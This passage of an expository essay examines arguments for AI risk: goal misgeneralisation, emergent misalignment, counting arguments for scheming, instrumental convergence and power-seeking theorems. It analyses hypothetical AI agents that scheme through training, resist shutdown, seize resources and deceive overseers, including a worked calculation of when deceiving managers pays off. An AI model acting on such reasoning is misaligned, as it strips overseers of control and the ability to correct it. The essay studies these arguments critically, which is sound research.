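p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η(R) and η(d) are the probabilities of each reward and each rule before seeing the path. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the program earns little reward in new surroundings, but its paths are on average more probable under the agent explanation. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a program that headed steadily for the old location of its goal, but only about 7% to one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point changed. Langosco and colleagues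 acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for large systems.

They also found that the CoinRun agent didn't have one consistent wrong goal. One part of it chose moves, while another part, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, away from the places where those estimates were highest. So "its goal was to go right" is a useful description of what the agent did, but it doesn't fit the critic's estimates.

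When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, the agent continued to favour that corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

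Developers also have to know what to vary. To prevent the container goal, the exporter's developers would need practice tasks in which containers left port but exports didn't grow. They would think of this only if they already suspected that the agent might confuse the two. More generally, two goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous in this way may lead to goal misgeneralisation. The proof doesn't show that the agent will learn the wrong goal, or that all goals are equally likely.

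Some recent work suggests that the choice is fairly predictable, at least in small agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training agents in over 100 ways and testing each agent in more than 250 new environments. It also presents a method for predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained, and the predictions fitted the results well. Nobody has yet shown that such methods work for large models, but if they did, developers could look for a bad goal before building the system.

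### What training fixes in language models

Language models have already learned many behaviours from text when their later training begins. Developers then reward some of these behaviours more than others, and the rewards can be slightly wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. The report distinguishes this from goal misgeneralisation because the feedback rewarded the wrong thing.

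Emergent misalignment is a more surprising way for training to go wrong. It can appear after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of examples, often about a single subject. One would expect this to have little effect on how a model handles other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, on prompts about those other subjects. It would count as emergent misalignment if fine-tuning on bad customs advice made a model recommend cruelty to a user who asked about family life.

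Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models learned their narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of their performance on the task. This helps developers who know to check for the problem. But larger models tended to become more misaligned (the correlation with size was 0.67), and companies keep building larger ones. Twelve models are too few to show how far that trend continues.

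These measurements are fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that superficial features of the training data strongly affected it. Earlier studies had reported that a little more training could undo the misalignment, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which covers eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets, reports that two models can have the same overall rate of misaligned answers but misbehave in completely different ways.

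A model's earlier training also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that models' internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning predicted how aligned their answers would be afterwards. This suggests that fine-tuning acts on tendencies a model already has, so developers seem less likely to be able to change its goals without changing anything else. A narrow mistake in training can affect unrelated behaviour, and perhaps good training can too.

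These studies are evidence that developers don't fully control what their models learn, which supports P2. None of them shows that a language model has acquired a harmful final goal, because a model can give vicious answers to a list of questions without pursuing anything from one conversation to the next. They are much weaker evidence about what a model would work towards over two years as an export agent.

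### Can anyone count the goals?

Some writers argue that bad goals are likely because there are so many of them. Suppose an AI understands that it is in training and wants to be deployed so that it can pursue its own goal later. It has a reason to behave well for now, whether its goal involves containers, paperclips or grains of sand. Joe Carlsmith calls such an AI a schemer. He argues that many goals could lead an AI to scheme and earn high reward, while an AI that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to do equally well, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. He puts more trust in a looser version of the argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and people should therefore take the possibility seriously unless they have a reason to think training avoids it.

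Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody about a neural network, the kind of system behind modern AI, that is learning to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every question has about 430 million digits. Requiring correct answers to 992 training problems removes only about 4,300 of those digits. Almost all of the remaining assignments give wrong answers to nearly every new problem. Networks do learn to add, even though one would expect from counting that they would memorize the training problems and fail on everything else.

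Belrose and Pope describe work in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do almost perfectly on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks were often very similar to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training avoids the bad ones because it strongly favours some solutions over others, so a count that treats all solutions as equally likely gives the wrong answer.

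Even treating all possibilities equally is ambiguous. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line crosses the circle. The chance that the part of the line inside the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if you pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random distance along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random. Similarly, a claim that most goals are bad is incomplete without an account of how training selects a goal.

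Defenders of the counting argument reply that they never meant all goals to be equally likely. Several readers of Belrose and Pope's essay propose giving more weight to simpler possibilities. This would explain why networks learn addition, since the rule for adding is much simpler than a long list of wrong answers. But they think most simple goals would still be bad for people. Another reader objects that the conclusion then depends entirely on the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that its chance of landing heads is close to 60%.

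A better reply is that testing a network on new problems, as in the addition example, can show that it has learned to add rather than only memorised its examples, but such tests can't rule out a schemer. A schemer would also answer new test questions correctly, because failing would reduce its chance of being deployed. This reply assumes an AI that already has a long-term goal and understands how training affects it. The reader who makes it thinks the CoinRun agents were far from capable of this, and is unsure whether it is a good way to think about current language models.

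Belrose and Pope doubt that future AIs will have separate goals of this kind. They think that an AI learns habits for different situations, and that people call the overall pattern a goal. The mismatch between the two parts of the CoinRun agent fits this view quite well. In their example, a hospital uses a program that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans, they expect it to pick something absurd, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers. That seems right for a program that only recognises patterns in old medical plans, but their example is less reassuring about an agent that can predict what blackmail would achieve.

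Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself may be 0.1% or less. Their criticism doesn't justify such a low figure. Refuting the only argument for a claim leaves the claim uncertain, and a probability this low requires positive evidence against it. They briefly give some. For example, neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer would have to behave very differently after noticing a subtle sign that nobody was watching. This is reasonable but modest evidence against scheming.

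What may be the best remaining argument for counting comes from a reply to *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, which says that almost any way of choosing a goal makes friendly ones rare unless somebody puts a lot of specific information into the process. Training does put in a lot, through human writing, examples and ratings, so the disagreement is about whether this information is the right kind and whether there is enough of it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for using an analogy to evolution, instead of a testable theory, to support their view that current methods will produce preferences very different from human ones. Counting possible goals doesn't provide a testable theory either.

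### Goals that training might favour

In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the wrong goals were similar to the intended ones. One agent went to the place where the coin used to be. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. These results make a container agent much more believable than a sand counter. But a goal close to the intended one can still be dangerous if an agent pursues it with great skill.

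Training might even favour goals that are dangerous because they are useful. In another of the experiments, an agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, although half were now useless. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

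Ngo predicts that, similarly, powerful AIs that learn difficult tasks in rich environments will come to pursue resources, power and their own continued operation as final goals, because agents with those goals do better in training. He adds that this depends on the environment, so an agent that never has a chance to improve itself in training would not learn to value self-improvement for its own sake. No one yet knows whether his prediction holds for large models, and the game about keys is weak evidence for it. If it does hold, an export agent whose practice tasks always went better with a bigger budget might keep increasing its budget long after exports had doubled.

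## Why would different goals call for the same means?

An export agent might also keep increasing its budget only because money helps with its other goals, and P3 is the same kind of claim about most goals and plans. Arbital's entry gives the example of visiting a distant planet and finding giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. You would guess that somebody had built them for a purpose, even without knowing what it was, because many projects require moving material and energy efficiently. Diamond and paperclip factories make very different things, but the best way to deliver power to them is probably much the same.

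Omohundro claimed that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Its designers would not have programmed any of this, but the robot cannot win a game if someone switches it off halfway through, and it can look further ahead with more computing power. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that Omohundro reasoned from microeconomics, not from speculation about machine psychology.

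*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists the drives that Omohundro identified: to improve oneself, to be rational, to preserve one's utility function (how much one values each outcome), to prevent counterfeit utility, to protect oneself, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. A robot that edited its own record of wins would produce counterfeit utility, so a robot that cares about real wins has a reason to make sure it never does this.

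### Useful means and likely behaviour

Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would make the agent's final goal more likely to be realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats these as separate claims. The first corresponds to P3, and the step from it to the second requires P4. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also separates them, according to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*.

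To show that a means is convergent, one has to show that the *best* plans for most goals include it, not just that it is better than doing nothing. Arbital's entry gives the example of someone who wants to go to San Francisco and is offered a plane ticket for $20,000. Buying it would be better than staying at home, but someone else sells tickets for $400, so the traveler has no good reason to pay $20,000.

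In symbols, let U_k measure how well an outcome satisfies goal k, and let E[U_k | π] be the result an agent expects from plan π. The best plan for that goal is

π_k = argmax_π E[U_k | π]

where argmax picks out the plan with the highest expected result. A type of plan X is convergent if π_k belongs to X for most goals k. As an arbitrary threshold, Arbital's entry suggests 90% of the workable goals that one could write as computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long. It doesn't carry out such a count, and relies on what seems intuitively likely.

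Intuition is fairly reliable for a broad category such as "acquire resources", because very few ambitious plans work best without resources, but it is much less reliable for a narrow one such as "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes". This matters for P3 because the dangerous means are often narrow. The export agent may need more computing power under nearly every plan, but it could rent servers instead of breaking into a rival's. Arbital's answer concerns a superintelligence that nobody can oppose. If such an AI could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by taking all the matter within reach, and could not make nearly as many by trading with people and respecting their property, its best plan would be to take the matter. Trading might still be the better plan for an agent that the police can stop.

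### Bostrom's five means

Self-preservation is the simplest of the means on Bostrom's list. An agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists. Clark quotes Russell as saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But this reason to stay in operation applies only if the agent itself has to fetch the coffee. A software agent can copy itself, so losing one copy may hardly matter. If the exporter planned to replace its agent with a better one that had the same goal, the old agent could help exports by shutting down.

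Bostrom considers keeping its final goals more fundamental for an agent than survival. If developers gave the container agent the goal of real export growth, it would stop sending out empty containers. That would be a loss by its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom lists several cases in which an agent might still change its final goals. It might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others check that it had done so, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. It might want to become more compassionate. It might also drop part of a complicated goal if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. People sometimes change their own goals on purpose, for example by having a child whom they expect to love for its own sake.

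Cognitive enhancement, meaning better thinking and more knowledge, helps an agent choose well. In the standard model, the value of information is the difference between the results an agent can expect with and without it. Suppose the exporter can send its seed drills to Brazil or Argentina. Exactly one of them is about to impose a ruinous tariff, and each is equally likely to be the one. Guessing gives a 50% chance of a sale, and knowing which country it is makes the sale certain, so the information is worth half a sale. If the drills are already on a ship that can only go to Brazil, the information is worth nothing because it can't change where they go.

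Learning also takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. A faster algorithm lets a program think more on the same computer, and better engineering uses less material and energy. The savings have to exceed the resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it. Whether an improvement is worth having also depends on whose goals it serves. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers opposed them with good reason, since the looms threatened to make their skills worthless. Even an AI that ruled the world might avoid a technology that rebels could use if its rule became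 unstable.

Bostrom makes his strongest claims about resources. With advanced technology, an AI could turn matter and energy into computers, living things, backup systems or defences, so having more of either could help with almost any goal. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to calculate how best to run the planet and to protect it. Collecting distant resources would also become easy, because one self-copying spacecraft could start a colonisation that needed no further effort from the AI. Bostrom argues that giving less weight to the distant future would not stop an agent from expanding, because it would discount the effort of launching another craft in 100 million years by the same factor as the benefit.

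He limits this claim to agents that have such technology and face no serious rivals. For an agent without the technology, more resources may not be worth the investment, and an agent that starts late may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach.

Most of these exceptions arise because a means takes too many resources or because other agents react to it. A very powerful AI would face fewer exceptions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* likewise concludes that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. P3 is therefore most convincing for AI that already has much of the strength P5 requires, and less convincing for an export agent that depends on a bank, a port and several shipping companies.

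### What counts as promoting a goal?

You have a reason to put up your umbrella if it will keep you dry, but not if it is full of holes or you want to get wet. Sharadin uses this example in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* to introduce the principle that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Almost all philosophers accept this principle. Bostrom's argument also needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence could have. Together, these premises imply that almost any superintelligence has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. The reasoning is valid, but whether the second premise is true depends on what "promotes" means.

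Sharadin considers two kinds of account of what it means for an action to promote a goal: probabilistic accounts, on which the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, and fit-based accounts, on which the action suitably matches the goal. He argues that neither supports dangerous convergence, and that accepting either one weakens the case for it. He concludes that arguments about instrumental convergence give people no reason to be scared unless somebody supplies a better account.

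Bostrom mentions chances in his definition, so the probabilistic account seems the natural one for him. But an action can make success more likely only in comparison with some alternative. The export agent might have a 30% chance of success if it does nothing, 60% if it seizes a rival's computers and 70% if it rents some. Seizing the computers would then promote its goal compared with doing nothing, but hinder it compared with renting.

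A defender could avoid the word "promotes" by comparing whole plans, as Arbital does. An agent that reliably picks the plan with the best expected result can be dangerous whatever philosophers decide about its reasons. This is a good answer to Sharadin, but it makes the defender's job harder. The defender now has to show that the best plans for most goals involve *extreme* amounts of resources, not just that resources are useful for nearly everything, and this depends on what else the agent could do.

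Philosophers have drawn much more hopeful conclusions from the same kind of reasoning. On a common reading that Sharadin describes, Immanuel Kant argued that people have limited minds and bodies and will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, so they all have a reason to want a world in which people help each other. The export agent is in a similar position as long as it needs dockers, lenders and customers. Kant's reasoning would be much less reassuring about an AI that could do all of the dockers' and lenders' work itself.

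### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more specific objection to Bostrom's claim about keeping one's goals in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The case for convergence relies on means-rationality alone, because it has to cover agents with almost any final goal. Southan and his co-authors argue that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

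In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, when nobody is offering her cake, and turns down a slice on Tuesday, when she no longer has the goal. She is never irrational about means, because she never fails to take the means to her goal while she has it.

The most direct reply is that Ronya made her mistake on Monday. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper adapts another of its examples, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is knowingly preventing it.

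Southan and his co-authors anticipate this. They answer that an agent that abandons a goal fails to achieve it only later, when it no longer has the goal. But as the critic points out, being irrational about means consists in not taking a necessary step, and an agent can skip a necessary step long before it fails. A man who wants to catch tomorrow's only ferry and throws away his ticket tonight has already made his mistake. The timing problem matters only if there is some reason to treat abandoning a goal differently from throwing away a ticket, and it is hard to see what that reason could be if Marian still cares about the wall when she decides.

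Other commenters make the point with two ways of adding up value over time. Let V_t(s_t) be the value of the state of the world at time t, judged by the goal that the agent has at that time. An agent could maximise either of these:

E[Σ_t V_0(s_t)], which judges every future state by the goal it has now

E[Σ_t V_t(s_t)], which judges each state by the goal it will have then

Suppose an agent can spend ten days making ten paperclips a day, or switch its goal today to baking cakes and spend the ten days baking ten a day. Under the first rule, keeping its goal is worth 100 and switching is worth nothing. Under the second, both are worth 100, if a cake counts for as much to the cake-baker as a paperclip does to the paperclip-maker. The second rule would also give the agent a reason to adopt a goal so easy that it could hardly fail. Southan denies that his argument assumes the second rule. He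 says an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still regard failures as irrelevant if they would come after it had given the goal up.

This may be a disagreement about what a goal is. One commenter says that if you tell your boss your goal is to finish a report, but you have no desire to finish it, you don't really have that goal. Southan defines a goal more broadly, as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and doesn't assume that a superintelligence would care about its goals the way people care about theirs.

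He also concedes that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely, and that AIs might preserve their goals for reasons other than means-rationality. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that rational choice favours keeping one's desires, even if they were picked at random. The timing problem therefore does not refute P3 for goal preservation, because P3 requires only that the means be useful. At most it refutes the stronger claim that any rational agent must protect its goals. That claim matters less for AI that companies build to finish long projects. An export agent that might suddenly stop pursuing exports would be hard to sell, so developers have a commercial reason to train agents that judge future results by their present goals.

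### From staying in operation to resisting shutdown

If people could always switch off a dangerous AI in time, the other means would matter much less. The usual argument that they couldn't is that self-preservation helps with many goals, so many agents will probably try to stay in operation, and will therefore probably avoid shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that this doesn't show that agents would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

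One gap is that an agent may have several final goals. Suppose the container agent's managers order it to shut down, and 1,000 fewer containers will depart if it does. But the agent also cares about respecting its managers' wishes, and it values obeying this order as much as 5,000 departing containers. Staying on would help with one of its goals but would be the wrong choice overall. To predict what it will do, we have to know all of its goals and how much weight it gives each.

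The argument also has to cover situations in which carrying on would lead to catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many final goals. An agent whose final goal is to double exports, for example, needs living customers abroad. Thorstad says one could fill this gap by assuming that agents place no final value on people's welfare and preferences, or that their other goals can often outweigh a catastrophe. He regards these as strong premises, and they don't follow from the fact that survival is useful.

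A request to stop can also change what an agent prefers. Thorstad describes his dog picking up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but once Thorstad tells him to drop it, he prefers to drop it. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once someone asked it to. The request would matter if the AI cared about what people want. An urgent request would also be evidence that its plan was about to go badly wrong.

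These objections are strong against the claim that any capable AI would resist being shut down. They don't apply to a container agent that has only one goal, understands why its managers are alarmed and needs nothing from them except the port. Whether developers are likely to produce such an agent is a question for P2. If training usually instils at least some concern for people's wishes along with other goals, that concern might be enough to make an agent stop when someone asks.

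Clark takes a different route to the same incentive and avoids having to say what most goals are like. He considers any goal that requires the agent to keep operating, with the same goal, for some length of time. Let X* be how much of the goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody ever intervenes, v the probability that people intervene, and L the average loss when they do. The agent can then expect to achieve

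X* − vL

This falls as v rises if L is positive and everything else stays the same, including the electricity, equipment and labour that people supply. If the container agent would send out 100,000 containers without an intervention, and there is a 10% chance of an intervention that would reduce the total by 60,000, its expected total is 94,000. Halving the chance of intervention would raise the expected total by 3,000.

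The result does not apply to every agent. Clark excludes goals that an agent can complete by delegating the work or by starting a process that runs by itself. He also assumes that the agent doesn't expect human intervention to correct its mistakes or teach it anything about its goal. If the agent thinks its managers' interventions will prevent more losses than they cause, L is negative and the agent has a reason to welcome them. Clark admits that his claim is nearly true by definition once all the conditions are in place.

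Good goals would not necessarily remove the incentive. An AI that wanted people to flourish would defeat its own purpose by killing them, but it might still mislead or bypass the few people who can stop it, such as operators and regulators, if it believed that would benefit everyone. Clark says the AI would count this as a harm if its idea of a good life included people having real control over what happens to them. Even then, if only the overseers' loss of autonomy counted, the harm might be small compared with the benefits the AI expected for everyone else.

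Clark concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". An agent could make itself indispensable, influence its overseers, remove them or simply comply, and his argument doesn't show which is best for it. Attempts to avoid intervention can also provoke it. Suppose the container agent can try to halve the 10% risk by deceiving its managers, but they will certainly intervene if they find out. It would gain 3,000 containers if it succeeded and lose 54,000 if it were discovered, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least about a 95% chance of working. An agent that its managers can often catch would do better to comply, but one that is much better at deception than they are at detecting it might not.

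## What do the mathematical results on power-seeking prove?

So far, the case for P3 has rested on examples and intuition. Several researchers have tried to prove something like P3 mathematically. Their theorems are about simplified agents in simplified worlds, so how much they support P3 depends on which simplifications the proofs need.

Most of the theorems use states, policies and reward functions. A state is one way the world could be, such as "forty containers on the quay, agent running". In each state the agent can choose among certain actions, and each action leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. A reward function R gives each state a number for how well it meets the agent's goal. Changing the numbers gives the agent a different goal in the same world.

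An agent passes through many states, so the model adds up its rewards over time. From a starting state s, a policy π has the value

V_R^π(s, γ) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ is the state one step later, and so on. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of an immediate one. An optimal policy has the highest possible value, written V*_R(s, γ).

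### Taking resources from places the agent ignores

Some sceptics expect a powerful AI to leave people alone, because the universe has plenty of resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model that bears on this. They divide the universe into n regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region and shares out its resources among them. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent judges the result by adding up how much it values the final state of each region,

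U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + U_n(s_n)

and it follows whichever possible strategy makes U largest.

The agent is indifferent to a region if it values everything that could happen there equally. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action within a region that gives back every resource it uses and produces some extra, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If a region to which the agent is indifferent contains a cheap lunch that doesn't interfere with the agent's other plans, at least one of the agent's best strategies takes resources from that region. If the extra resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best strategies do.

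A little concern for the region doesn't change this. Let u be the best total that the agent can reach in the other regions without help from region i, and let b be a total that it can reach there with the extra resources. Let Δu_i be the most that any change in region i could matter to it. Every best strategy then takes resources from region i if

b > u + Δu_i

Suppose the container agent cares about a fishing village beside the port, but nothing that happens to the village matters more to it than sending out 5 containers. If the village's electricity would let it send out 108 containers instead of 100, all of its best strategies use that electricity. If the gain would be only 3 containers, the theorem doesn't settle what it will do.

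Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy "Bit Universe". Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. Burning a 0 or a 1 turns it into an X permanently and yields one unit of energy, which the agent can use to turn a 0 into a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight than others. If people live in a region with no weight, and the other regions have enough 0s to improve, every best strategy burns all of the people's bits or all but one. If the agent does value their region, it still leaves at most one 0 there, even if the people liked their 0s, because whenever two are left it can burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1.

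The proofs are easy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect them to look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing. But under their model, a sceptic would have to argue that stripping the Earth would use up more of the agent's resources than it yielded, which is difficult when each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. Pointing out that the asteroid belt has more energy than the Earth isn't enough, because the agent could use both. As in Arbital's paperclip example, the agent trades with people only while trade brings in more than taking what they have.

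The model's agent knows the result of every action it could take. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only artificially, for example by removing its actions once certain regions enter certain states. The theorems therefore support the part of P3 about resources but have little bearing on the part about staying in operation.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds the result about indifferent agents plausible but not new. He compares it to his own indifference to the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning. For agents that do care about people, he points out that the designers of the Bit Universe agent could give the human region a large weight, so that the agent would have reason to move resources into that region. He also suggests that an agent could multiply the value of each act by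 the probability that people would judge it morally non-catastrophic.

A large weight would make the agent care about the human region without making it respect what people want there. The Bit Universe agent would still turn their 0s into 1s. Thorstad's other suggestion is better because it refers to people's own judgements. But it would work only if developers could get an agent to adopt that rule and estimate the probability honestly, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems don't show whether they could.

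### Counting relabelled goals

In the model with regions, everything depends on what the agent values. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what optimal agents usually do when one knows their environment but not their goal. They measure the power that an agent has in state s as

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is an average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution D. For each reward function, the formula takes the value the best policy would achieve from s and subtracts the reward for s itself, which the agent can't affect because it is already there. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is narrower than the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, because it also depends on how much reward the functions in D assign to those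 outcomes.

Suppose, for example, that a manager is about to switch off the export agent. If the agent lets her, it stays in Off permanently. If it stops her, it can settle permanently in one of three markets, A, B or C. Let the reward for each state be a separate random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In Off, the agent gets a single reward, which averages 1/2. If it can choose among the markets, it gets the largest of three rewards, which averages 3/4. These averages are the POWER of being switched off and of still having the choice.

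The figures depend on the distribution, though. For someone who is certain that the agent gets its only reward from being off, Off has the highest POWER of all. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold however one starts. They take any reward function and consider all the ways of handing out the same rewards to different states. They call this set of relabellings an orbit. Option X is at least as good as option Y for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit,

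number of relabellings that make X better ≥ number of relabellings that make Y better

They define "most" in the same way for distributions over reward functions.

Suppose the export agent cares only about where it settles, and one of the four outcomes has a reward of 1 while the others have 0. There are four relabellings, with the reward at Off, A, B or C. Shutting down is best when the reward is at Off, and staying on is best in the other three. If the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead, there are 24 relabellings. Off has the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is again best in three quarters.

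The margin isn't always so large. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, there are six relabellings. Staying on is better in three of them, and in the other three, Off ties with the best market. The definition of "most" allows any number of ties.

We can prove without counting that the relabellings favouring shutdown don't outnumber those favouring staying on. If a relabelling makes Off the single best outcome, swapping the rewards of Off and A makes A the best, so the agent should stay on. This swap pairs every relabelling that favours shutdown with one that favours staying on, and no two share a partner.

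The general theorem uses the same trick for agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. Suppose that one choice leads to a set M of long-run outcomes and another leads to a set N, where an outcome can be a single state or a cycle that the agent goes round for ever. M contains a copy of N if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every outcome in N into one in M. If it does, and the outcomes share no states with one another in ways that upset the swap, then

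P(an outcome in M is optimal) ≥_most P(an outcome in N is optimal)

where ≥_most stands for the vote within each orbit. If M also contains something extra that would be the best outcome for some goal, the reverse doesn't hold.

Shutdown usually leads to one final state, so it tends to be a worse choice than any that leads to several. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost can kill the player and end the game. Staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most ways of rewarding the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

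The results include a version for agents that discount later rewards. It applies only when the options after one choice match the options after the other step by step, including their timing, and few environments are that regular. Where it does apply, keeping options open can mean acting cautiously. For example, a robot crossing a room has a reason not to break a vase straight away, because that would reduce its later options.

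The theorem about long-run reward concerns where an agent ends up, not how it gets there, and in some environments a detour to gain POWER would waste time for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also assume a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully, and a perfect policy. They don't claim to understand when an agent that seeks POWER would disempower others. Clark mentions POWERplay, a set of software tools that Gladstone AI produced in 2022 to measure these incentives in simulated settings, including some with several agents. The tools are useful for studying how one agent's options affect another's, but the simulations are still much simpler than a port with customs officers and competitors.

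### Imperfect and trained agents

Real systems don't have perfect policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, rely on a weaker assumption, that changing a system's settings can redirect it. One of their examples is a rule that takes a number θ from 1 to 6, picks A if θ is 1, and picks B otherwise. It isn't trying to maximise anything. But if you swap 1 with any other number, the rule switches from A to B, and it picks B for five of the six settings. In general, a rule p is retargetable from A to B if there is a relabelling φ of its settings such that

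p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

When B is the larger set of outcomes and there are enough relabellings of this kind, most settings lead the system to B. Suppose the export agent picks the best of its four outcomes 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. It ends up in Off 70% of the time if the reward is in Off, and 10% of the time if the reward is in one of the markets. So even though the agent often chooses at random, it is likely to stay on under three of the four relabellings.

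Turner and Tadepalli contrast such rules with a "stubborn" one that picks A whatever its settings, to which the theorem doesn't apply. An export agent that had learned to stop whenever a manager asked, whatever its other goals, would be stubborn in this useful sense. The extension therefore answers the objection that real AI is too imperfect for the theorem to matter, but developers could still try to train an agent whose response to shutdown doesn't vary with its other goals.

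A more serious gap is that the vote counts every relabelling equally, while training favours some goals over others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the "training-compatible goal set", the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and then faces a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that it will probably avoid shutdown.

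Take the simplest case, in which the export agent's practice tasks never involved Off, A, B or C. Goals that rank these four outcomes in any order would fit its training, so the count would again be three to one. If its training had included many shutdown requests and rewarded it for obeying them, many of the goals that favour resistance would no longer fit. The agent might still resist in circumstances very different from those in its training.

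Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the most relevant of these to P2 and P3 together, because it starts from the goals compatible with training. Clark points out that it is a proof about goals the agent is assumed to have, not an experiment on trained agents. Like other results that count goals, it also depends on how likely training is to produce each one.

### Thorstad's objections

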